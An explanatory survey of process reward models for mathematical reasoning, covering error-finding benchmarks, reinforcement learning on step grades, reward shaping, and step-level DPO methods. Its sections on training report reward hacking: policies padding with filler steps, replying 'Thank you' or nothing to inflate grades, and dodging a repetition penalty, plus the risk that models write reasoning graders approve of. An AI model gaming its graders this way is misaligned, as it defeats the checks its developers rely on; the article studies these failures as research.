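Jia and colleagues prove that, with a small enough $\alpha$ and a mild condition on the data, the best possible grader labels every point correctly. The theorem assumes that a solution is marked wrong exactly when it contains an error, which is false when a flawed solution reaches the right answer by luck. The main experiments also used $\alpha = 1$, where no step can weigh more than about 2.7 times as much as another, so the method stays fairly close to a plain average.

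### Graders that write a critique first

The PRMs described so far return a number without explaining it. A language model can instead work through a solution in writing and then name the first wrong step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (October 2025) distinguishes such "generative" graders from "discriminative" ones, which only output scores.

A grader that writes a critique can redo a calculation. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. A solution used the identity $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$. In its critique, the model substituted 30 degrees, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and correctly identified that paragraph as the first error. Writing critiques takes more compute, however. The researchers had open models write eight critiques per solution and took the most common verdict, whereas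 a discriminative PRM reads the solution once.

A critic can also supply training labels for a cheaper PRM, which then learns to reproduce its verdicts without writing anything.

### Finding the first error

ProcessBench, built by Zheng and colleagues, directly tests how well models locate errors. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder competition sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error in each solution or accepted the whole solution. A solution was kept only if three experts agreed, with at most five consulted. This rule excluded about 30% of solutions, so the benchmark probably underrepresents the hardest ones.

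If $a_e$ is a grader's accuracy on solutions with an error and $a_c$ its accuracy on sound ones, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}.$$

This formula penalises graders that accept nearly everything. One PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 95% of the sound solutions from Omni-MATH but located only 4% of the errors, so it scored 7.7.

The table combines results from Zheng and colleagues and Jia and colleagues. The first six graders all start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

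| Grader | Step labels or other training signal | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to write a critique | None | 26.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 59.2 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| OmegaPRM | Rollouts with binary search | 44.8 | 18.4 | 30.8 |
| Implicit PRM | Final answers | 45.2 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| LCA | Final answers | 65.7 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| PRM800K | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
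| GPT-4o, critique | None | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, critique | None | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, critique | None | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The best small PRM by far was trained on human labels. Its lead was largest on the hardest problems, even though all of its labels came from MATH. Writing a critique did not help a weak model, as the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 19.9 as a critic and 56.5 after training on PRM800K. Training in long reasoning seems to matter more, since QwQ-32B-Preview scored 22 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size from the same developer.

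LCA's lead over other methods that use no human labels is less certain. Jia and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using the MATH part of ProcessBench. Excluding that part, LCA's lead over the next-best 7-billion-parameter grader, which learns to rank steps using rollout labels, shrinks from about 2 points to 1. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the lead is much larger, 37.6 to 30.9.

Jia and colleagues also turned PRM800K's human step labels into one verdict per solution. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a grader trained on those verdicts nearly matched one trained on the step labels. This suggests that much of the weakness of outcome labels comes from counting flawed reasoning as correct, and less from failing to mark the faulty step. The verdicts still relied on people checking the steps.

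### Good selectors can be poor error finders

The Qwen team at Alibaba expected rollout labels to work if it had enough of them. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, report that they did not. The researchers trained the same kind of PRM on labels from rollouts, from a large language model acting as judge, and from people:

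| Labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The labels rank in opposite order on the two tests. The PRMs differ little in how well they select answers, and none did better than choosing the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. The differences in how well they locate errors are too large to dismiss.

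Rollout labels are noisy because they measure how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct. On hard problems, continuations often fail even after a correct step, so correct steps get negative labels. The PRM trained on the team's rollouts accepted only 54% of the sound solutions from Omni-MATH, compared with 95% for the PRM trained on a judge's labels. Wrong steps can also get positive labels, as in the average-speed example. The labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations, and may not suit solutions by other models.

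Best-of-N selection hides these faults because it counts a right answer as a success even when the reasoning is wrong. Among solutions with right answers in ProcessBench, experts found an error in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. A PRM that rejects such a solution is correct, but the rejection may lower its best-of-N score. Zhang and colleagues also found that many existing PRMs gave their lowest score to the step with the final answer, which suggests that these PRMs had largely come to grade outcomes instead of steps.

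To address this, the team kept a training solution only if the rollouts and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the solutions passed. The PRM trained on them located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. Hard labels also worked much better than soft ones after the filtering, a difference that noise had previously hidden.

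Jia and colleagues found the same split. Math-Shepherd located errors less well than the implicit PRM but scored higher on MATH-500 selection, 53.8% to 49.6%. LCA did best at both, though its selection score of 55.2% was only a point above the next method's.

Choosing among finished solutions is also easier for a PRM than guiding a search through unfinished ones. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin and Pleiss (2025) used one of Qwen's PRMs to choose which partial solutions to extend. The search took more computation than best-of-N selection and was not significantly more accurate. The test had only 23 problems, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but Cinquin and Pleiss also found that the PRM's scores became less reliable later in a solution and on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

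Even a model that identified errors perfectly would not measure a step's credit, because credit also depends on how often the policy recovers from mistakes. In a survey of credit assignment, Zhang therefore treats PRM scores as proxies unless they are calibrated against continuations or other interventions.

### Results and tests from 2026

Human-quality labels remained hard to replace in 2026. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduces a method that improved on an ordinary supervised PRM by 9.2% on ProcessBench. However, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which the Qwen team released in January 2025 and trained on much more step-level data, had the best overall score in the paper's comparison. A PRM trained on automatic pseudo-labels scored very poorly.

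These comparisons cover small graders that need little compute, so they do not set a limit on how well AI can find errors. Critiques by o1-mini, a model from 2024, already scored more than twice as high as LCA. A grader used for training has to be accurate and also need little enough compute to run on every solution.

Newer benchmarks test more than finding the first error in a mathematical text. *GPRM* (2026) describes PRMBench, in which the model must find all the errors in a solution, and Agent Error Bench, in which it must find the first critical error in tasks such as online shopping and, in one version, identify the part of the system responsible. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses VisualProcessBench, a set of 2,866 solutions to problems with images, in which people labelled 26,950 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral.

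## What happens when a model is trained on the grades of its steps?

A grader that picks good solutions from a finished set can still be a poor training target. Selection leaves the solutions unchanged, but training changes the policy in whatever direction raises its grades, so the policy drifts towards text that the grader overrates.

The simplest failure can happen even when every grade is correct. Suppose a process reward model (PRM) gives the five steps of the failed average-speed solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, with the 0.1 for "30/15 = 3". Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards, which gives 3.7 here. If the model inserts five filler steps that restate the question, and each gets 0.9, the total rises to 8.2. A flawless five-step solution would get only 4.5. Scoring the solution by its lowest grade instead would give 0.1 however much filler the model added.

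### Graders that accept wrong steps

Real graders also make mistakes, mostly the more harmful kind, which is accepting wrong steps as correct. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM recognised 95.4% of the correct steps on PRMBench but only 30.7% of the wrong ones. They partly blame the training data. In PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are.

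They also calculate how accepting wrong solutions limits best-of-N selection. If a share $p$ of a model's attempts is right and the grader accepts a share $a$ of the wrong ones, then even with unlimited attempts the chance of selecting a right one is at most

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,a}.$$

For $p = 0.2$ and $a = 0.3$, the limit is 45%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that rejecting right solutions only slows selection, but this is true only if the grader never accepts a wrong one. If the grader in this example also rejects half of the right solutions, the limit falls to 29%.

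The exact solution of the shared objective multiplies a text's probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, so with $\beta = 0.1$, an undeserved reward of 0.5 multiplies a step's odds by about 148. Agrawal and colleagues reduced the problem by training the grader to rank a right next step above a wrong one when both follow the same text, but their grader still accepted 47.1% of the wrong steps on PRMBench.

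### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with the minimum. Its method, PURE, gives the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and gives later steps zero. PURE needs bad steps to have negative scores, so the table converts the invented grades to a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows each step's credit before PPO or a similar algorithm subtracts a baseline.

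| Step | Grade | Sum of this and later grades | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the data | 0.8 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| 2. Chooses the plan | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| 3. 30/15 = 3 hours (the mistake) | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 4. 150 km and 5 hours | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5. 150/5 = 30 km/h | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

When the grades are summed, even the mistake gets a positive return, because good grades follow it. PURE prevents those later grades from offsetting the mistake, and it doesn't penalise the later steps for it. But it penalises the good plan as heavily as the mistake, so its penalties separate the mistake from the steps after it but not from the plan before it.

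In practice, PURE multiplies each grade $r_i$ by a weight and then adds up as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i.$$

With a small $\tau$ (0.1 in the experiments), nearly all the weight falls on the lowest grade.

A solution from training shows how the sum misassigns credit. Asked to rotate a complex number around a point, the model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and six solution steps, some of them incorrect. The sum gave the thinking steps +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave all six solution steps negative amounts, including the correct ones. Training on such credit taught the model to think about problems without solving them. PURE's weights made all nine steps less likely and penalized the first incorrect one most.

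Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. One version of PURE used only the step grades. Another added a check of the final answer for a tenth of the problems. For comparison, they also trained with the answer check alone. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests. (For step grades alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the published average is 49.3%, but the individual scores give 48.3%.)

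| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Answer check only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| Step grades only | 45.6% | 48.3% | 40.3% |
| Step grades and some answer checks | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

Step grades alone did about as well as the answer check, and the combination did best on all three models. The combination's 5-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less reliable than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from nine more correct answers on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. Speed was the clearer benefit, since training with step grades needed about 30% as many updates as training with the answer check to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

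With the ordinary sum, training collapsed after 25 updates, whether or not the reward included answer checks. By update 80, average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below the untrained model's.

### The failures that remained

Reward hacking still occurred with the minimum, but it started later. In every run that used step grades alone, the model eventually raised its grades while getting fewer answers right, in one case starting at update 270. It had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The PRM grades each step using only the text up to that point, so its grade for such a step can't reflect that no solution follows. Adding some answer checks fixed the problem.

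The baseline caused another failure. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average reward per step, solutions with more steps lost more reward, so the model learned to write each solution as a single step, which defeats the purpose of grading steps. Subtracting a baseline per token avoided this problem.

The answer check also failed to prevent repetition. In a run with doubled step rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that passed the check because they still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving zero reward to solutions with too much repetition, but the model began repeating itself in ways their formula did not detect. The PRM didn't catch these solutions either, since its training data contained none like them.

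### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Taking the minimum is a repair for grades that were never meant to be added up. One can also start from the other end and ask which step rewards are safe to add. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, answered this for reinforcement learning in general. The answer is shaping, which came up earlier with DPO: take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add

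$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Every policy that is best with the added reward is also best without it, and vice versa. They also proved a converse: any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless one knows more about the task.

With $\gamma$ equal to 1, as it is for text, the intermediate potentials cancel and a whole solution gains only $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$. The start is the same for every solution to a problem, and the theorem requires $\Phi$ to be zero at the end, so nothing the model writes can change this gain.

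Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, quotes a 1998 experiment that shows what can happen when the reward is not a difference of potentials. The experimenters rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. With a difference of potentials, the penalty for riding away would have cancelled the reward for riding towards the goal on each circle. A model can similarly collect reward by adding filler steps graded 0.9 each, but a reward for *changes* in the score would give those steps nothing.

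This protection limits what potentials can do. They leave every advantage unchanged, so they would not change the update at all if the averages were exact. They can only speed up learning, by moving the reward closer to the step responsible for it.

### Why the advantage works and the action value can fail

The change in the chance of success after a step is the advantage, and Jia and colleagues, who proved the earlier result on learning from totals, show that it is a valid step reward. The chance of success does not even have to be that of the model in training. Take any policy $\mu$, pay the model $A^\mu$ at each step in place of the original reward, and its expected total becomes

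$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

Since $J(\mu)$ does not depend on the policy $\pi$ being trained, the best policy is the same as before. The proof is the telescoping sum from the first worked example, where the failed solution's advantages added up to −0.5. If $\mu$ fails from every point, every step has zero advantage except a correct final step, so the reward reduces to the ordinary outcome reward.

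Many PRMs instead predict a step's action value $Q^\mu$, the chance of success *after* the step, because their labels come from rollouts. Adding up action values can favour the wrong solution, as Jia and colleagues prove with a problem of two choices. The first choice leads to B or C and gives no reward. At B, the second choice gives a reward of 1 or 0, and at C the reward is 2/3 or 1/2. The policy $\mu$ goes to B, and it makes the worse second choice at either B or C.

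| Route | True reward | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, better choice | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, worse choice | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, better choice | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, worse choice | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A model trained on action values goes to C and loses a third of the possible reward, because summing those values counts the chance of success at C twice, once when the model arrives and again when it collects the reward. Such rewards don't always fail. Math-Shepherd's PRM, which learned from rollout labels, raised accuracy when its developers used it in PPO.

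The theorem also covers advantages that a network has only estimated. If its typical (root-mean-square) error on the training data is $\varepsilon$, the policy that is best according to the estimates falls short of the true best by at most

$$2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ is again a coverage coefficient, this time for the worst-covered policy. The guarantee is therefore empty in just the situation where reward hacking occurs, when the policy moves to text that the grader has hardly seen.

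### Rewarding progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, had already built a training method on advantages of this kind. Each step of the model's solution gets the coefficient

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,A^\mu(s,a).$$

The first term comes from the outcome reward. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, is the step's progress as measured by another policy $\mu$, called the prover.

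The prover has to be a different policy from the model being trained, because otherwise the second term would push in the same direction as the first and add no information. The prover also cannot distinguish good steps from bad if it is so weak that it fails after any step, or so strong that it succeeds after any step. Setlur and colleagues prove that training improves fastest when the prover's advantages vary widely across the steps the model might take and do not conflict too much with the model's own advantages.

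A convenient family of provers lets the model try $K$ times and keeps a right answer if there is one. Where the model succeeds with probability $q$, such a prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. In the average-speed problem this gives:

| Prover | Advantage of the plan | Advantage of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| Best of 4 attempts | +0.06 | −0.65 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.00 | −0.03 |

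With 32 attempts, the prover almost always recovers from the mistake, so the mistake barely affects the grade. But on hard problems, extra attempts strengthen the signal. A step that raises the model's chance of success from 1% to 3% raises its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts from 4% to 11%, an increase almost four times as large.

The theorem's guarantee about the best policy does not directly apply to this method, because Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress. If each step also received the prover advantages of all later steps, their sum would telescope, and the average update would point the same way as with outcome reward alone. Leaving out the later advantages therefore lets the prover change what the model learns.

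Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters were trained on MATH using networks that predicted the prover's advantages. Their accuracy was more than 7% higher than with an outcome reward model, and they reached the same accuracy with five to six times fewer samples. The best prover for both sizes was the fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model, so a weak model helped to train a stronger one. The trained models also solved more problems when given up to 128 attempts. With 64 or more attempts, the 2-billion-parameter model did worse after training on outcomes alone than it had after fine-tuning, perhaps because its solutions had become too similar. The baseline was a learned reward model, so the five- to sixfold gain in sample efficiency may not hold when the baseline checks answers directly.

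Rewarding a strong prover's action values failed as the theory would suggest. The models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover still succeeds from a rephrased question, so every repetition earns a high reward.

### Updating the grader during training

Even a sensible step reward becomes less accurate as the policy changes. PRIME, the method introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025), keeps training the grader alongside the policy. Its grader is the implicit PRM, which learns from final answers and scores each token by its implicit reward.

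The policy, the grader and the reference model all start as copies of the same network, so every token's implicit reward is zero at first. In each round, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems. An automatic check gives each solution an outcome reward, and PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard. The grader then learns to predict the outcome rewards. Each token's advantage is the sum of two parts. The first is the sum of the implicit rewards from that token onwards, after subtracting a baseline from each. The second is the solution's outcome reward minus the average outcome reward of the other three solutions to the same problem.

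PRIME also sums its rewards but did not collapse, so summation cannot fully explain the failures that Cheng and colleagues saw. PRIME probably avoided collapse partly because an implicit reward is a change in the score of the text so far. Filler that is equally probable under the grader and the reference model scores zero before the baseline is subtracted, whereas a PRM that grades correctness would give it 0.9.

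Starting from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome reward alone in 40% of the updates. After 240 updates, the average of the scores on seven mathematics and programming tests was 41.0% with PRIME and 38.1% without its step rewards, up from 28.8% before. (The published average for the run without them is 36.9%, but the individual scores give the higher figure.)

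Updating the grader was essential. Cui and colleagues also trained one in advance on 500,000 extra solutions and left it fixed. At first it was good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but it got steadily worse as the policy changed, while the updated graders improved. An updated grader worked better when it started from the plain fine-tuned model than when it started from the specially trained grader. These tests concern whole solutions, so they do not show that PRIME penalises the faulty step. Because its grader learns from final answers, averaging the two speeds would still earn credit.

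### Punishing early errors more

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, use where an error occurs as well as whether one occurs. They studied models that answer open-ended questions about medical images. When the first invalid step came earlier, the final answer was wrong more often and more of the later steps were invalid. This is a correlation, and harder questions could cause both early errors and wrong answers.

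Their method, MRPO, has GPT-5-mini judge each sentence against a reference explanation and the correct answer. If the final answer is right, the solution keeps its GRPO advantage $A$. If it is wrong, valid steps get $+|A|$, and an invalid step in position $k$ of $K$ gets

$$-\exp\Big(1 - \frac{k-1}{K-1}\Big)\,|A|.$$

The factor falls from 2.72 at the first step to 1 at the last. In the average-speed solution, the mistake in step 3 would get $-1.65\,|A|$ and the good plan would get $+|A|$, whereas GRPO would penalise both equally. The formula also rewards valid sentences that contribute nothing, which encourages padding. A penalty for solutions with fewer than 4 or more than 10 steps limits the padding.

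MRPO raised the average accuracy of four models by 2.5 to 4.0 points on five tests with kinds of images not used in training, and its average was higher than GRPO's for all four models. The share of early failures fell from 58.6% to 13.4%, but that drop is harder to interpret than the accuracy gain because the researchers analysed failures using the same criteria that MRPO had rewarded.

### Reasoning that people can endorse

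Beyond efficiency, a reason to grade steps is that outcome reward reinforces any reasoning that reaches the right answer, even if it is lucky or deceptive. If people, or graders trained on their judgements, reward the steps, training favours reasoning that people have looked at and accepted. According to Jia and colleagues, the advantages of process supervision include making a model's decisions easier to interpret and making it possible to correct mistakes in solutions whose final answer is right.

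Whether a method offers this benefit depends on what its step reward measures. Setlur and colleagues reward a step for progress, whether or not it is correct, and argue that a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer. Their method could reward a shortcut that nobody would endorse, as long as the prover succeeds after it. PURE's grader, by contrast, was trained on steps that people had marked as right or wrong.

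Under the shaping theorem, a step reward that leaves the best policy unchanged cannot make a sound derivation preferable to a lucky guess with the same answer. To favour the derivation, developers have to change the best policy, and then the grader's errors change it too. Rewarding the visible reasoning can also make it less informative about how the model reached its answer, since the model may learn to write what graders approve of.

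## Can preference training compare single steps instead of whole answers?

When every step earns a reward, the policy can exploit that reward for as long as reinforcement learning continues. DPO can use judgements of steps more sparingly, by training only on the step where a solution goes wrong and a correct alternative to it. The steps before the error become part of the prompt, so training no longer penalizes a good plan for a later mistake. Everything the model wrote after the error is also left out.

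### Step-DPO

Lai and colleagues build such pairs in three stages. First, the model solves problems with known answers in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer. A person or GPT-4 then finds the first wrong step, number $k$, in each solution. Finally, the model generates several continuations from the correct steps before it. If a continuation reaches the right answer, its first step becomes the chosen step $s_w$, and the faulty step becomes the rejected step $s_l$. Because a right answer can follow a wrong step, a person or GPT-4 may have to check the chosen steps as well.

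The loss has the same form as ordinary DPO's, but the steps $s_w$ and $s_l$ replace the solutions $y_w$ and $y_l$, and the shared beginning $s_{<k}$ joins the prompt:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(s_w|x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w|x,s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(s_l|x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l|x,s_{<k})}\right).$$

In the average-speed problem, the prompt now contains the question, the list of data and the plan. The rejected step is "the second part takes 30/15 = 3 hours". If the chosen step is the same sentence with 2 hours, the words before the digit cancel, and the update essentially pushes the model towards "2" and away from "3". Steps 4 and 5, which added and divided correctly, get no penalty. Step-DPO also stops penalizing good early steps such as the plan in step 2, but it doesn't reward them, even though the plan's true advantage was +0.3.

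About 10,000 pairs were enough for the main experiments. The larger models went through them four times in batches of 128, which comes to roughly 310 updates. Accuracy on MATH changed as follows:

| Fine-tuned model | Before | After Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 7 billion parameters | 54.8% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeekMath, 7 billion | 52.9% | 54.1% |
| Qwen1.5, 32 billion | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 56.9% | 59.5% |
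| Qwen2, 72 billion | 61.7% | 64.7% |

Step-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO was also wider on the largest model. Lai and colleagues suspect that larger models have more unused ability for the method to bring out. Step-DPO also raised the score of Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a finished chat model, from 69.4% to 70.8%. A GPT-4 version from late 2023 scored 64.3%, and GPT-4o scored 76.6%.

Who writes the correct step may matter too. The small Qwen2 model reached 55.8% when it was trained on its own corrections of faulty steps and 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote the corrections. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's wording, which they say is so improbable under the model that training struggles to make it likely. The difference is 35 problems out of 5,000, so it is weak evidence by itself.

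### When a pair of steps measures an advantage

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, connect step pairs to advantages. Suppose that both steps follow the same beginning, written by the model, and that the winner is drawn by the Bradley–Terry formula with the steps' advantages as scores. The ideal policy under DPO is then

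$$\pi^*(s|x,s_{<k}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(s|x,s_{<k})\; e^{A(s)/\beta}.$$

This is also the solution of advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, in which a model imitates its own steps, each weighted by $e^{A/\beta}$.

Suppose the model writes the wrong division in step 3 one time in eight and the right one otherwise, and that its chance of success is 0.1 after the wrong division and 0.9 after the right one. The average chance of success is 0.8, as before, so the advantages are −0.7 for the wrong step and +0.1 for the right one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the right step against the wrong one grow by a factor of $e^{1.6}$, or about 5, and the probability of the mistake falls from 12.5% to 2.8%.

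Step-DPO does not quite meet the theorem's condition, because the correct step always wins in its pairs. It therefore treats a fatal error the same as one the model usually recovers from.

Setlur and colleagues' experiments also depart from the theorem. They sampled eight wrong solutions per problem and used rollouts to estimate the value of each step, counting a success if any of five attempts was correct. They then cut each solution off after the first step with the lowest value and used the truncated solution as the rejected text. The chosen text was a complete correct solution, which need not share the rejected text's beginning. The method therefore avoids penalizing anything after the lowest-value step, but it still penalizes correct steps before it.

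It still worked much better than ordinary DPO. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions, and fine-tuned DeepSeekMath 7B and Llama 2 7B on them. Further training on a model's own correct solutions helped as much as doubling the number of synthetic problems. When the truncated wrong solutions were added, the gain matched that of using eight times as many problems. Ordinary DPO with random pairs of right and wrong solutions brought no improvement over fine-tuning.

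The eightfold figure represents a smaller gain in accuracy than it suggests. The error rate after fine-tuning on $D$ synthetic problems fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. If those trends hold, eight times the data cuts errors by about 27% on GSM8K but only 10% on MATH, where an error rate of 50% would fall to 45%.

Wrong solutions also helped remove bad habits that the model had learned from correct ones. In one correct solution about how much more money Betty needs for a wallet, the model doubled the price to $200 for no reason and then went back to the right sum. A model that imitates such solutions learns the unnecessary step too. When Setlur and colleagues planted steps like this in correct solutions and trained a model on them, it did worse than before. Step-level training then raised its accuracy by more than 6%. The researchers improved results on MATH further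 by also treating low-value steps in *correct* solutions as rejected text.

Step-level training depends on the value estimates for each step. If a model has learned to write a pointless step and still finish correctly on the training problems, rollouts will give that step a high value, and training will reinforce it. A related failure occurred on a path-finding task. Step-level training solved the task when it started from a lightly fine-tuned model. It changed nothing when it started from a model that had memorised the training examples, because the value estimates on those examples already rated the decisive step as safe as any other.

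### Making mistakes on purpose

*Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids searching for the error by controlling where it starts. It takes a correct solution, keeps the first few steps, and has the model write the rest at a raised temperature, which makes it pick unlikely tokens more often. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step to at most 1.4, because a sudden jump produced garbled text. If a continuation ends in a wrong answer, it becomes the rejected text, and the rest of the original solution becomes the chosen text. The DPO loss covers only what follows the shared steps. Lu and colleagues mix these pairs with ordinary ones.

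No person or stronger model has to read the solutions. But the error could be anywhere after the restart, so training also penalises correct steps between the restart and the error, as well as later steps that follow correctly from it. Mistakes made at high temperature may also differ from those the model makes in normal use.

With equal amounts of data, the results on MATH were:

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Step-Controlled DPO |
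|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, the researchers' own fine-tuning | 43.2% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 55.8% | 57.5% | 58.1% |

The new method leads in every comparison, but the size of the lead is uncertain. On the MathCoder model, ordinary DPO fell from 42.9% to 41.1% when trained on more than twice as much data, and that drop accounts for most of the difference between the two methods.

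### Weighting all the steps

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO throws away every step but one. They go back to pairs of whole solutions and give each step its own weight in DPO's gradient. If a process reward model gives step $i$ the score $r_i$, the weights are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{ (chosen)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{ (rejected)}.$$

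Training gives the most weight to the best steps in a chosen solution and to the worst steps in a rejected one. The process reward model (PRM) needs no separate step labels, because each step gets the same label as its whole solution. A correct step in a failed solution is therefore labeled as bad, but with 32 solutions per problem the PRM can learn which kinds of step tend to precede success.

The weighting is milder than it looks from the formula. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ at 0.5, no step can weigh more than $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times as much as another. If the PRM scored the failed average-speed solution perfectly, the mistake would get 22% of the penalty and the good plan 15%. The weights also add up to 1, which divides each solution's gradient by roughly its number of steps. This division would remain with $\gamma$ set to 0, although Xu and colleagues state that this setting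 gives back ordinary DPO. The division may contribute to the method's stability.

Their results on MATH include a re-evaluation of Step-DPO:

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

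Step-DPO's gains of about one point on the last two models match what Lai and colleagues had reported. Full-Step-DPO leads clearly on the first two, where Xu and colleagues trained with the published Step-DPO pairs, which other models had written. On the last two, which Lai and colleagues had trained themselves, it leads by 0.3 and 0.5 points, even though it used up to 16 pairs per problem. Ordinary DPO's collapse on Qwen2-7B must come from the particular training recipe, because Lai and colleagues had seen a small gain with DPO on the same model.

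### Pairs from a tree

Two branches from the same point in a tree of solutions share every earlier step, so their next steps form a pair. *SPPD* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree for each problem with two possible next steps at each point, and scores every step with an existing PRM. It keeps a pair if the two scores differ by more than 0.5. In one example, the shared steps have reduced $64^2 - 36^2$ to $(64+36)(64-36)$. The chosen step works out the two brackets as 100 and 28 and scores 0.934. The rejected step multiplies them to get 1400 instead of 2800 and scores 0.258.

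SPPD also uses the size of the difference. It subtracts a margin inside the loss,

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(s_w) - \hat r(s_l) - \gamma\,[V(s_w) - V(s_l)]\big),$$

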